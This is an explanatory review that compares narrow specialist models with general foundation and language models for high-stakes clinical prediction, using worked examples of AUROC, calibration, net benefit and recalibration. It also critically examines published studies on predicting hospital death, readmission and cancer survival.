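# Narrow specialist models versus general foundation models in high-stakes prediction

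## The two kinds of model and how their predictions are judged

A specialist model is a machine-learning model trained on labelled data to make one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower will default. A foundation model is first trained on broad data, a stage called pretraining, and can then be used for many different tasks; the language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. Hospitals, banks, engineering firms and weather services can now use either kind to make forecasts, and a bad forecast can lead to deaths or large financial losses. Besides a model's accuracy, a doctor or lender needs to know whether events given a 20% risk happen about one time in five, and whether anyone can tell beforehand which cases the model will get wrong.

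When a patient on an ordinary hospital ward starts breathing faster overnight, a doctor must decide whether to move them to the intensive care unit (ICU). Delay is dangerous. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of six hospital warning systems, cites earlier evidence that transferring patients within four to six hours of their meeting the criteria for deterioration may improve outcomes. But the ICU has few beds, and an unnecessary transfer takes one away from another patient. The doctor would like a model to estimate the chance that this patient will die or need intensive care within the next day.

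### From decision trees to agents

eCARTv5, an early warning score for hospital wards, is at the narrow end of the range. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The model consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees added together, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its 97 inputs include age, vital signs, laboratory values, nurses' records and the time of day. The researchers divided 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals into eight-hour blocks. They trained the model to predict, from the data at the start of a block, whether the patient would die on the ward or go to the ICU before the block ended. Few blocks ended in either outcome, so they discarded blocks without one until half of the remaining examples had the outcome. They then tuned the settings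 by cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until each fifth has been used for testing. On the ward, the model's only output is a score between 0 and 100, which it produces whenever a new measurement reaches the record.

A foundation model for one type of data can predict a wider range of outcomes. *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation* (Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ETHOS, which treats a patient's history as a sequence of coded events (diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results), much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. ETHOS learned from about 270,000 such histories to predict what comes next, without being given particular events to look for. To estimate the risk of an ICU admission, the researchers have it continue the patient's history at least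 a hundred times and count the continuations that contain one. The same continuations also give the risk of death or of a long stay, without retraining. These estimates have some sampling noise. At a true risk of 10%, a hundred continuations leave a standard error of three percentage points.

A general language model takes the record as text, and the doctor can ask it almost anything. One of the prompts in *EHR-R1* (2025) asks whether a patient will go to the ICU within 12 hours after the emergency room. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) sets two commercial models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, beside four clinicians on questions of this sort. How a probability comes out of such a model is clearest in the work of Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*. Their invented specimen is a man of 67 who arrives by ambulance, short of breath, with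 a heart rate of 118 and a blood pressure of 96 over 58. The program writes these facts into the prompt, adds the question whether the visit will end in admission, and lists the possible answers under single letters. The model gives every letter a score ℓ as the next piece of text, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

T is a constant, the temperature, that makes the probabilities more or less extreme.

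An agent is a general language model set up to choose and carry out actions with software tools. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of 100 tasks based on real consultations, agents look up records, place orders, prescribe drugs and write the documentation, using an average of 27 tool calls per task. On the ward, an agent might detect the fast breathing, estimate the risk and request the ICU bed. The agent can also use a specialist model to make the estimate. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes AgentMD, which selects a suitable ready-made clinical risk calculator and runs it.

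### Two meanings of "narrow"

eCARTv5 is narrow twice over. It has learned from one kind of record, labelled for one outcome, and it can only emit one score. Discussions of narrow AI often run these two properties together, though either can occur without the other.

Tabular foundation models combine very broad training with a very narrow output. After reading labelled rows from any table, such a model predicts the missing entry in a column and attaches a probability to it. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) documents the latest in a family of these models. The family's developers generate artificial tables from random webs of cause and effect and train a network to fill in the missing column. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) puts the number of artificial tables used for TabFM, a competing model, in the hundreds of millions. To use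 TabPFN, a hospital would supply the rows of former patients with their outcomes and add a row for the new patient. As *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains, the labelled rows serve as context and leave the network's weights unchanged. A bank could apply the same network to its loans the next day.

Time-series foundation models, which continue any sequence of measurements, also have broad data but a narrow task. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) point out that these models extend to new series but not to new kinds of problem, whereas a language model can take on a different task. Conversely, a trading program that has learned from a single market's prices has narrow data but can do considerable damage if it can place its own orders.

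Arguments for narrow models rely on either their narrow training data or their restricted output, and evidence for the benefit of one is not evidence for the other. If specialists predict better because they have seen only their own task, that is a reason to restrict training data. If they are safer because they output only a number and so cannot prescribe a drug when they are wrong, the same reason applies to TabPFN, and to a language model from which the hospital reads only a probability, as in Lee and colleagues' work. Even a restricted output does not guarantee safety, because a doctor who always follows the score in effect turns it into an action.

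### Ranking patients and stating probabilities

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model's yes-or-no answer is right. It is a poor measure for rare events. Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate, according to Churpek and colleagues, so a program that always answered no would be right at least 95% of the time but miss every patient who deteriorated. Researchers therefore look at the probabilities behind the answers. The ten patients below are invented, and Model B's probabilities are Model A's divided by ten.

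| Patient | Deteriorated within a day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 3 | no | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| 4 | yes | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 5 | no | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 6 | no | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 7 | yes | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 8 | no | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 9 | no | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10 | no | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who deteriorate above patients who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four patients in the table deteriorated and six did not, which makes 24 pairs. Patients 1 and 2 outrank all six stable patients, patient 4 outranks five of them and patient 7 outranks three. The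 ranking is therefore correct in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. Both models have the same AUROC because dividing the predictions by ten does not change their order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a real model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but using the model would then lead to advice against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

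Suppose the hospital moves every patient whose predicted risk is 20% or more. This threshold means accepting up to four unnecessary transfers for each necessary one. With Model A, the doctors move seven patients, including all four who deteriorate. With Model B, they move nobody, because its highest prediction is 9%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend comparing models like these by net benefit, which is the share of all patients who are true alarms minus a weighted share who are false alarms. The weight is t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, so here it is 0.25. Model A's net benefit is 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.325, compared with 0.25 for moving all ten patients. Model B's is 0, the same as leaving everyone on the ward.

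What Model B lacks is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A crude check compares totals: Model A's probabilities add up to 3.75 expected deteriorations and Model B's to 0.375, while four occurred. The expected calibration error (ECE) is finer. The analyst sorts the predictions into groups by stated probability and averages the gap between statement and outcome, weighting each group g by its size:

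ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |mean stated probability in g − observed frequency in g|

With the patients split into two groups of five, Model A's mean prediction for the upper group is 0.60, which matches the three in five who deteriorated. Its mean prediction for the lower group is 0.15, against an observed rate of 0.20, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.025. Model B's gaps are 0.54 and 0.185, so its ECE is 0.36.

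Ten patients are enough for a worked example but too few for a meaningful ECE. Even with thousands of patients, ECE depends on how the analyst divides them into groups, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a group. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which compares models on 241 tables, uses 15 groups of roughly equal size; five or ten is common in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of the whole calibration curve.

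The Brier score takes in ranking and calibration at once. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Model A gets 0.156 and Model B 0.356. A forecaster who knew only that four patients in ten deteriorate and gave everyone 40% would get 0.24, beating Model B. The same forecaster would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so good calibration is of little use without discrimination. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score, so a developer has no incentive to distort them. But the score also depends on how common the outcome is. A constant forecast at the true rate gets 0.25 for an event that happens half the time and 0.01 for one that happens once in a hundred, so Brier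 scores from different datasets are not comparable. The formula also varies between papers. Zhao and colleagues sum over both answers, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no outcome.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities using a few local labelled cases, without retraining. In the common logistic version, the analyst fits two numbers, a and b, so that logit(new p) = a + b × logit(old p), where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can make a model like B usable but cannot correct poor ranking.

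All of these measures are averages over many patients, but a doctor has to make a decision about one. Failure predictability is how well one can tell beforehand which cases a model will get wrong. If Model A answers yes above 50% and no below, it is wrong about patients 3, 4 and 7. Patients 3 and 4 have the probabilities closest to 50%, so a hospital that sent its two least certain cases to a senior doctor would have had a chance to catch both mistakes. Patient 7, at 20%, looked fairly safe, and nothing in the output indicated the error. The 20% was not necessarily a bad estimate, since one in five such patients should deteriorate. Zhao and colleagues study failure predictability for whole datasets by trying to predict how well models will do on a table from 62 of its measurable properties, including its size, its missing values and how closely its columns are related to the outcome.

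### New hospitals and old test cases

Zero-shot use means using a model on a task without training it on labelled examples of that task. TabPFN falls outside this definition when it is given local labelled rows, although its weights never change. A model used zero-shot may still have been trained on other data from the same hospital. Lee and colleagues gave MedJev no labelled outcomes, but they had adapted it on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database that also supplies their test patients. This overlap matters more if the training text included the test patients' own notes.

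Most models are used on patients who differ from those in their training data, a problem called distribution shift. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for detecting such shifts, defines them as changes in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of patient features X and outcomes Y. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) explains that parts of this distribution can change separately. In a covariate shift, the patients differ but the same features still carry the same risk, as when a model trained on younger patients is applied to older ones. In a concept shift, the risk attached to given features changes, perhaps because doctors have revised a treatment protocol. In a label shift, the disease becomes more or less common while its symptoms stay the same. In practice, these shifts occur together. When Churpek and colleagues took eCARTv5 from Illinois to hospitals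 in four other states, the share of patients with sepsis rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of Black patients fell from 32% to 14%.

Label shift shows why a model's ranking of patients tends to hold up better in a new setting than its probabilities. Suppose a model is trained on examples of which half have the outcome, as the trees in eCARTv5 were, and is then used on a ward where 3% of patients deteriorate. If nothing else differs, the correct odds are the model's odds multiplied by 0.03/0.97. A raw output of 50% then corresponds to a 3% risk, and an output of 90% to a risk of about 22%. This correction doesn't change the order of the patients, so the AUROC stays the same.

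Researchers test how a model handles shift by holding back cases that differ from the training data. Prior Labs distinguishes between grouped splits, where the test cases come from a group absent from training (such as a new hospital), and temporal splits, where they come from a later period. A random split of one hospital's records doesn't test how the model handles a new group or a later period.

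Contamination can also make the test unreliable. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) defines it as the inadvertent inclusion of test samples in the pretraining data, which makes it hard to tell generalisation from memory. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) showed that language models of that time had memorised many popular tabular datasets, and warned that without a check for this, one might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 often beats traditional statistical learning. In forecasting, the leak can be indirect. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data include the German DAX share index through the COVID-19 crash. When asked to "forecast" the American S&P 500 over the same weeks, it can reproduce the crash even though the American series was not in its training data. An advantage of pretraining only on artificial tables is that it keeps test samples out of the pretraining data,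 but developers may still tune their design choices to well-known benchmarks.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both models need the same inputs. If the language model reads doctors' notes and the tree-based model sees only vital signs, any difference in accuracy may come from the notes rather than the model. The inputs must also exclude anything recorded after the decision. For predictions made 24 hours after admission, Lee and colleagues removed diagnoses timestamped at discharge, because they would have revealed what happened later. The models also need the same test cases. Zhao and colleagues give every model the same rows and splits, so that an unusually easy set of patients helps all of them alike.

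A fair comparison needs a strong, well-tuned specialist model. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found many papers on genomics, satellite images and time series that compare a new foundation model only with other foundation models, which they call "a comparison echo chamber". How much tuning is enough is a matter of judgement. Zhao and colleagues make a serious effort, trying 50 configurations of XGBoost, a standard program for gradient-boosted trees. But they set aside a fifth of the training rows to choose the best configuration and do not then refit it on all the rows. A hospital building its own model probably would.

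A specialist model should be compared with current general models. Lee and colleagues compared their 2026 model with published results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, the newest of which dates from 2024. Beating those models does not show that a specialist would beat the general models a hospital could use today.

A comparison should state how many labels each model received. eCARTv5's trees were trained on about 900,000 labelled admissions, while a language model used zero-shot gets none, so if the trees predict better, the extra labels may be the only reason. A clinic with 300 past cases can't assume the same result. Lee and colleagues handle this well by varying the number of labelled patients given to the specialist model to find the point at which local training becomes the better option. The count should also include labels used for recalibration, which takes 50 to 200 patients with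 their method.

Measurements made under these conditions can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that the argument should accompany a system from early development until it is retired.

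## Predicting death, readmission and cancer survival from patient records

Early tests on hospital records clearly favoured the specialist models. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025), Brown and colleagues found that gradient-boosted trees predicted better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's general language models. They also noted that the language models were improving with each release. GPT-4 was the fairest model on the researchers' chosen measures, but it predicted poorly, and a model that barely distinguishes between patients has little opportunity to distinguish between them by race or sex. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now long out of date, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline for later comparisons.

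### Structured records and doctors' notes

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made a much wider comparison, testing 15 general language models, 11 conventional models for structured records (tables of laboratory values and vital signs) and five text encoders. A text encoder is a fairly small language model that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Researchers then train it on labelled notes to predict one outcome, which makes it a specialist.

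On structured records, specialist models predicted more accurately than general models when they had many labelled examples to train on. AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital records, reached an AUROC of 0.943 for death in hospital after training on 8,750 patients from MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.860 for GPT-4o. For readmission within 30 days, the best of the trained networks scored 0.825 and GPT-5 scored 0.657.

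The ranking changed when Zhu and colleagues gave the specialists only ten labelled patients, five with the outcome and five without. AdaCare's AUROC for death fell to 0.800, below GPT-4o's 0.860. This result is the main evidence that general models lead when labels are scarce, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers describe GPT-4o's score as zero-shot, but the prompt contained example cases, and without them GPT-4o scored 0.762. Only 17 of the 200 test patients died, so an AUROC of this size has a standard error of about 0.05. On a second dataset, of COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital, gradient-boosted trees trained on ten patients scored 0.994, leaving a general model almost no room to do better. The number of labels a specialist needs therefore depends partly on how clearly the data indicate the outcome.

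The models made their predictions at discharge, using structured records from the whole hospital stay. Readings from a patient's last day before death usually look quite different from those from a survivor's last day before going home, so the outcome was very clear in the data. A doctor deciding on the first night has none of those readings and so could not expect AdaCare's score of 0.943.

The notes have the same problem, but worse. For MIMIC-IV, Zhu and colleagues used discharge summaries, which doctors write after the outcome is known. The general model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.979 for death in hospital using these summaries. The researchers had deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can still reveal a death in other ways, for example by describing a change to comfort care. Because of this leak, the score is weak evidence of how well the model forecasts death. The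 researchers acknowledge the leak and call the task document classification.

The fair test uses an older database from the same hospital, MIMIC-III, and only the notes that staff wrote in the first 24 hours. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.908, GPT-5 had 0.898, and GatorTron, the best of the trained encoders, had 0.880. The general models still scored higher, but only 20 of the 200 test patients died. By a standard approximation, the standard error of GatorTron's AUROC is about 0.05, nearly twice the gap between it and DeepSeek-R1. The encoders also received at most 512 tokens (pieces of words), which a day's notes can easily exceed, while the general models received up to 8,192. In the encoders' favour, GatorTron's pretraining had included MIMIC-III notes. On balance, this is reasonable evidence that a general model can match a trained encoder at reading early notes, but fairly weak evidence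 that it is better.

OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 at predicting readmission from discharge summaries, ahead of every trained model. This task should be a genuine forecast, because readmission happens after discharge. But the test appears to have included the 17 patients who died in hospital, since the published counts of 53 positive and 147 negative cases add up to all 200 patients. Those 17 could not be readmitted, and their summaries would help a model recognise them.

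Giving a general model more of a patient's record did not always improve its predictions. GPT-5 scored 0.976 when predicting death from the discharge summary alone, 0.813 from the structured record alone, and 0.920 from both. A specialist network that learned how to combine the two sources scored 0.956, slightly better than AdaCare alone.

Grundmann, Frick and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about notes in *CliniBench*. Three trained encoders consistently outperformed 12 general language models at predicting patients' discharge diagnoses from MIMIC-IV admission notes.

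The two results probably differ because the tasks do. Whether a patient will die depends mostly on how ill the patient is, and a model can learn to judge that from general medical writing. A list of discharge diagnoses also depends on which conditions a particular hospital records and how specifically. An encoder trained on that hospital's records can learn these habits, but a general model has no access to them. Grundmann and colleagues also found that the general models improved notably when the prompt included similar past patients, which fits the idea that local habits were the missing information. The 512-token limit may also explain some of the conflict, since it held back the encoders in *ClinicRealm*.

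### How many labels a specialist needs

Lee and colleagues found a similar division between severity of illness and local practice. Their model, MedJev, is a small general language model that runs on a laptop. Twenty-four hours after admission, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for XGBoost. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.006 in XGBoost's favour to 0.054 in MedJev's, so the two are best treated as tied.

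XGBoost was clearly better than MedJev at predicting emergency admissions, scoring 0.809 to 0.745 at triage and 0.824 to 0.742 two hours after arrival. Even a simple model based on word counts beat MedJev at predicting stays longer than a week, by 0.734 to 0.688. No model predicted readmission well, with the trained models and MedJev all scoring between 0.65 and 0.69. Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends on clinical severity, whereas admissions and discharges also depend on a hospital's policies and resources. That seems right, since medical textbooks explain why low blood pressure is dangerous but don't cover how many beds a particular hospital has free.

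The specialists were at a disadvantage, however, because Lee and colleagues gave them at most 1,000 labelled examples for each outcome, although 265,273 labelled admissions were available for training on death. The table shows how many labels a specialist needed to match MedJev. Its last column gives a rough estimate of how many of those patients had the outcome, based on the outcome's frequency in the test set.

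| Outcome | Frequency | Labels needed to match MedJev | Of which with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency admission, predicted at two hours | 45% | about 100 | 45 |
| Emergency admission, predicted at triage | 38% | about 200 | 76 |
| Stay longer than seven days | 23% | about 200 | 46 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 21% | about 1,000 | 205 |
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | more than 1,000 | more than 26 |

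No specialist matched MedJev on death, but the last column suggests that this may be because the specialists saw too few deaths, rather than because death is especially slow to learn from local data. For three of the other four outcomes, a specialist needed between 45 and 76 patients with the outcome to match MedJev. For death, the experiment stopped when the specialists had seen about 26. The full training set contains nearly 6,000 deaths. A large hospital with that many would train on all of them, and XGBoost might well overtake MedJev with far fewer. The experiment tested the position of a small clinic with a few hundred past admissions and perhaps five deaths among them.

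XGBoost may not be the best specialist model for predicting hospital death. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), it scored 0.868 on this task in MIMIC-IV, while a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) trained on the same kind of records scored 0.911. These scores can't be compared directly with MedJev's, because the patients and the time of prediction may differ. But the transformer's lead over XGBoost is nearly twice as large as MedJev's.

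MedJev may also have gained from the hospital notes on which Lee and colleagues adapted it. Without this adaptation, Qwen3.5-9B, the general model underlying MedJev, scored 0.899 for predicting death, about the same as XGBoost, a specialist model whose training data included about 26 deaths. MedJev's extra 0.027 comes from some combination of its training to answer structured questions and its exposure to the notes. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, and a hospital elsewhere could count only on the benefit of the structured-question training.

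The confidence intervals also seem too wide. With the 33,234 test admissions listed for this task, the interval around 0.926 should be about a third as wide as the published one. The death rate in the results (2.6%) differs from the rate in the description of the data (2.2%). The researchers probably scored only a subset of the admissions, which would explain why the results are too imprecise to establish a difference of 0.02.

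### The Cedar agent on three hospital tasks

In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) built Cedar, a system that queries a general model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, several times for each prediction instead of once. They call it an agent, although it follows a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't choose its own actions. The program first adds a few sentences from medical guidelines to the prompt. The model then estimates the risk and lists the values in the record that support its estimate. Next, the program checks each value against the record and deletes any that don't match, while the model reviews the evidence in a second call and may revise the estimate. Finally, the model answers the original question three more times with some randomness. Cedar's prediction is the average of the checked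 estimate and the mean of the three repeats.

Palacios and colleagues designed Cedar for children with diabetes, and in that group it beat the trained models on nine of 11 comparisons. The margin was large for abnormal blood fats in children with type 2 diabetes (0.782 versus 0.576) and small for most other outcomes. Confidence intervals overlapped for every outcome except blood fats. These conditions favoured a general model, because the trained models used standard, untuned settings and few children had the relevant test results to learn from.

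The same researchers then ran Cedar on adults in MIMIC-IV, changing only the guideline sentences. They gave the specialist models 2,239 labelled patients for each of three tasks and tested every model on another 250.

| Task | Test patients with the outcome | Cedar against the best trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of discharge | 50 | ahead, 0.852 to 0.830 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 62 | behind by 0.041 |
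| Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours in the ICU | 34 | behind XGBoost by 0.073 |

All of these gaps are uncertain. Palacios and colleagues estimate that for hospital death, with 34 deaths in the test, chance could produce a difference of up to about 0.09 in AUROC. They still call Cedar's result on this task a clear loss, and other measures support them. Cedar did much worse than XGBoost on the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk die. On readmission, the best trained model reached only 0.687, compared with 0.615 for LACE, a score that doctors can work out by hand.

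The three studies of hospital death fit a fairly consistent pattern, in which specialist models do better relative to general models when their training data include more deaths. With about 26 deaths in its training data, XGBoost scored 0.023 below MedJev. With about 300, it scored 0.073 above Cedar. AdaCare, trained on data with 722 deaths, scored 0.083 above GPT-4o. The studies also differ in their patients, models and time of prediction, so they don't isolate the effect of adding more deaths to the training data. Still, one would expect this pattern if a general model starts with a fixed amount of medical knowledge and a specialist keeps improving as it is trained on more deaths.

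Cedar's extra steps contributed little to its accuracy. In type 2 diabetes, a single call to the same Claude model scored about as well on average (0.806, compared with 0.812 for Cedar and two reduced versions of it). On MIMIC-IV, Cedar beat the single call only at predicting death within a year. The steps did produce a list of evidence that a doctor can check, at about ten cents per patient. Only four of the 70,246 values that Cedar cited in the diabetes study did not match the record.

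Accurate citations did not make Cedar's mistakes easier to spot. Two specialists in childhood diabetes read its evidence and reasoning for 63 cases, without seeing its probability or the outcome, and gave the prediction they thought the evidence supported. Cedar was wrong in 31 cases, and in 29 of those at least one of the doctors reached the same wrong answer. They saw only the evidence Cedar had selected, so they might have done better with the full record. But a hospital that relied on doctors to catch errors by reading Cedar's explanations would have caught few of them.

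Many of the errors came from Cedar repeating the patient's last known condition. In a separate review of 82 cases, its answer matched that condition in 91% of the cases where the condition was available. The match was about as frequent for patients whose condition was about to change as for those who stayed the same. A trained classifier could not predict the changes much better from the same records, so the records may not have contained the necessary information.

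### Correcting risks that are too high

MedJev did far worse when judged on its probabilities rather than its ranking of patients. Its average predicted risk of death in hospital was 31.2%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286, compared with 0.014 for XGBoost.

Other general models make the same kind of error. In *ClinicRealm*, clinicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen predictions from the best general model for each task. By Zhu and colleagues' count, 60 were false alarms, 24 were correct predictions that nothing would happen, 15 were correct alarms and one was a missed case. In 28% of the false alarms, at least one clinician found an error of fact in the model's reasoning, such as an illness the patient didn't have. (The researchers also conclude that flawed logic is typical of missed cases, but they had only one to look at.)

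In the diabetes study, when Cedar wrongly predicted high blood pressure, it put the child's risk at 60% to 72%, though only 9% of all the children had the condition. Its Brier score for this outcome was 0.436, compared with 0.080 for a forecast that gave every child the average risk. Palacios and colleagues found that Cedar did worse than this constant forecast on all three harmful outcomes they studied and better on all four beneficial ones, such as good control of blood sugar. Their explanation is that the model classifies a child as "at high risk" and reports a high number without adjusting for how uncommon the outcome is.

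This affects any yes-or-no rule built on the probabilities. A hospital that flagged every child with a predicted probability above 50% would raise many false alarms about high blood pressure. Palacios and colleagues instead used the training patients to set a separate threshold for each outcome. This raised Cedar's average Matthews correlation, which measures how well yes-or-no answers match what happened (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), from 0.36 to 0.48. A provider can update a chat model at any time unless its version is fixed, and the hospital would then need to check whether the thresholds still work.

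Recalibration can remove much of the error. Lee and colleagues use Platt scaling, the two-number adjustment described earlier: logit(new p) = a + b × logit(old p). If MedJev predicts that a patient has a 31% risk of dying, for example, the old p is 0.31.

1. The hospital collects some past patients whose outcomes it knows and runs MedJev on each of them.
2. It converts every prediction to log-odds. For 31%, the odds are 0.31/0.69 = 0.45, and the logarithm of that is −0.8.
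3. It chooses the a and b that make the known outcomes most probable. This is an ordinary logistic regression with one input. Say the result is a = −2.8 and b = 1.
4. The patient's new log-odds are −2.8 + 1 × (−0.8) = −3.6.
5. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^3.6) = 0.027, or about 3%.

When b is 1, the adjustment divides every patient's odds by the same number, here about 16. One of Lee and colleagues' invented patients is an 81-year-old woman in intensive care with heart failure, failing kidneys and a drug infusion to maintain her blood pressure. MedJev predicts an 86% risk of death for her, which the adjustment lowers to 27%.

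The value of b strongly affects the predicted risk for a patient like her. With a = −2.4 and b = 1.5, the first patient's risk still falls from 31% to about 3%, but hers falls only to 58%. The hospital needs to know what happened to very sick patients to tell these two adjustments apart, and a small sample contains few of them. At a death rate of 2.6%, we would expect one or two deaths among 50 past patients and about five among 200.

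With all this done, Lee and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for death, better than XGBoost's. Their summary attributes this to 50–200 labelled patients, but their detailed results give an ECE of about 0.03 with 50 and at least 0.014 on every yes-or-no task with 200, so the 0.007 must have required more than 200. An ECE of 0.03 is also less impressive than it sounds, because death is so rare here that predicting zero risk for every patient would give an ECE of 0.026.

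Palacios and colleagues had similar success with Cedar. After they fitted the adjustment on training patients, the average ECE on the test patients fell from 0.222 to 0.064. The average Brier score improved from 0.234 to 0.151, beating the constant forecast's 0.209. The ranking did not improve, as expected from the mathematics.

Adding the true frequencies to the prompt, including how often a child's condition changes, lowered ECE to 0.096. But Cedar then relied even more on the last known condition, and it caught 31 of the 277 patients whose condition changed, down from 51. The averages improved because most patients' conditions don't change, though doctors often want a prediction in order to identify the patients whose conditions will.

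Recalibration requires few local labels compared with training a specialist model. But a hospital has to recalibrate separately for each outcome, and its sample must include enough deaths to correct the predicted risks for the sickest patients.

### Estimating how long a cancer patient will live

*Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) compares a general language model with specialist models at predicting cancer survival. The researchers turned each patient's data, such as stage, spread, treatment and genetic results, into a short written description and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol to predict survival, without training it on local cases. The specialist models were random survival forests, which combine many decision trees to predict the time until an event. The researchers trained a separate forest for each of five cancers in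 each of two groups of patients. One group came from MSK-CHORD, a public dataset, and the other from the Providence hospital network, whose data is private, so the language model can't have memorised it.

Some survival times are censored, meaning only a minimum is known, because the patient was still alive when the study ended or had lost contact with the hospital. A woman last seen alive after two years, for example, survived at least two years. Leaving such patients out would make survival look too short, because long survivors are the most likely to be alive at the end. Treating the last visit as the date of death would have the same effect.

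To measure errors in years, Zambrano Chaves and colleagues replaced each censored patient's unknown survival time with an estimate. On this measure, GPT-5.6-Sol came fairly close to the forests, though both kinds of model made large errors for anyone planning the rest of their life. For lung cancer in MSK-CHORD, GPT-5.6-Sol's average error was 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for the forest. For pancreatic cancer in Providence, it was 2.93 against 2.77. The language model had the smaller error for prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, 5.52 years against 6.58. It trailed by more for colorectal cancer in Providence, 7.71 against 6.54.

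The measure becomes less reliable as more patients are censored. More than half of the Providence patients with breast cancer were still alive after 20 years, so most of the survival times in that comparison are estimates, which the researchers had to cap. The true errors are probably larger than the published ones. GPT-5.6-Sol had a smaller error than the forest on this cancer too, but that is weak evidence that it predicts survival better.

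The results for ranking were different. Ranking is usually measured by the concordance index, or c-index, which extends the AUROC to survival times. It is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who died first. A pair is comparable only if we know who died first. Suppose Anna died after one year, Ben was last seen alive after two, and Carla died after four. Anna forms a comparable pair with each of the others because she died before both. Ben and Carla aren't comparable, because Ben might have died in the third year or might still be alive. If a model predicts that Anna will survive two years, Ben one and a half, and Carla five, it orders Anna and Carla correctly but not Anna and Ben, so its c-index is 0.5, the same as expected from random guessing.

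GPT-5.6-Sol had a lower c-index than the forest for every cancer in both groups of patients. For prostate cancer in MSK-CHORD, the language model had the smaller error in years, but its c-index was 0.75 and the forest's was 0.82.

The two results are compatible. If two patients live for two and four years, a model that predicts three years for both is off by only one year on average but doesn't show who is at greater risk. A model that predicts four and seven years is off by two and a half years on average but ranks the patients correctly. A general model that estimates typical survival for each cancer well, but is less able to distinguish one patient from another, would produce results like GPT-5.6-Sol's. Such predictions may be acceptable for a patient who wants a rough prognosis, but they are much less useful to a hospital deciding who should be seen first.

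GPT-5.6-Sol also tended to be too pessimistic. Its average survival curves matched the real ones over the first few years and then fell below them, for nearly all the cancers. MedJev erred in the same direction when it inflated risks of death, although GPT-5.6-Sol's error appears mainly at long horizons. The forests erred in both directions, depending on the cancer and the hospital. The language model was consistent from one run to the next. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues repeated the MSK-CHORD predictions three times, a typical patient's estimate varied by about a quarter of a year.

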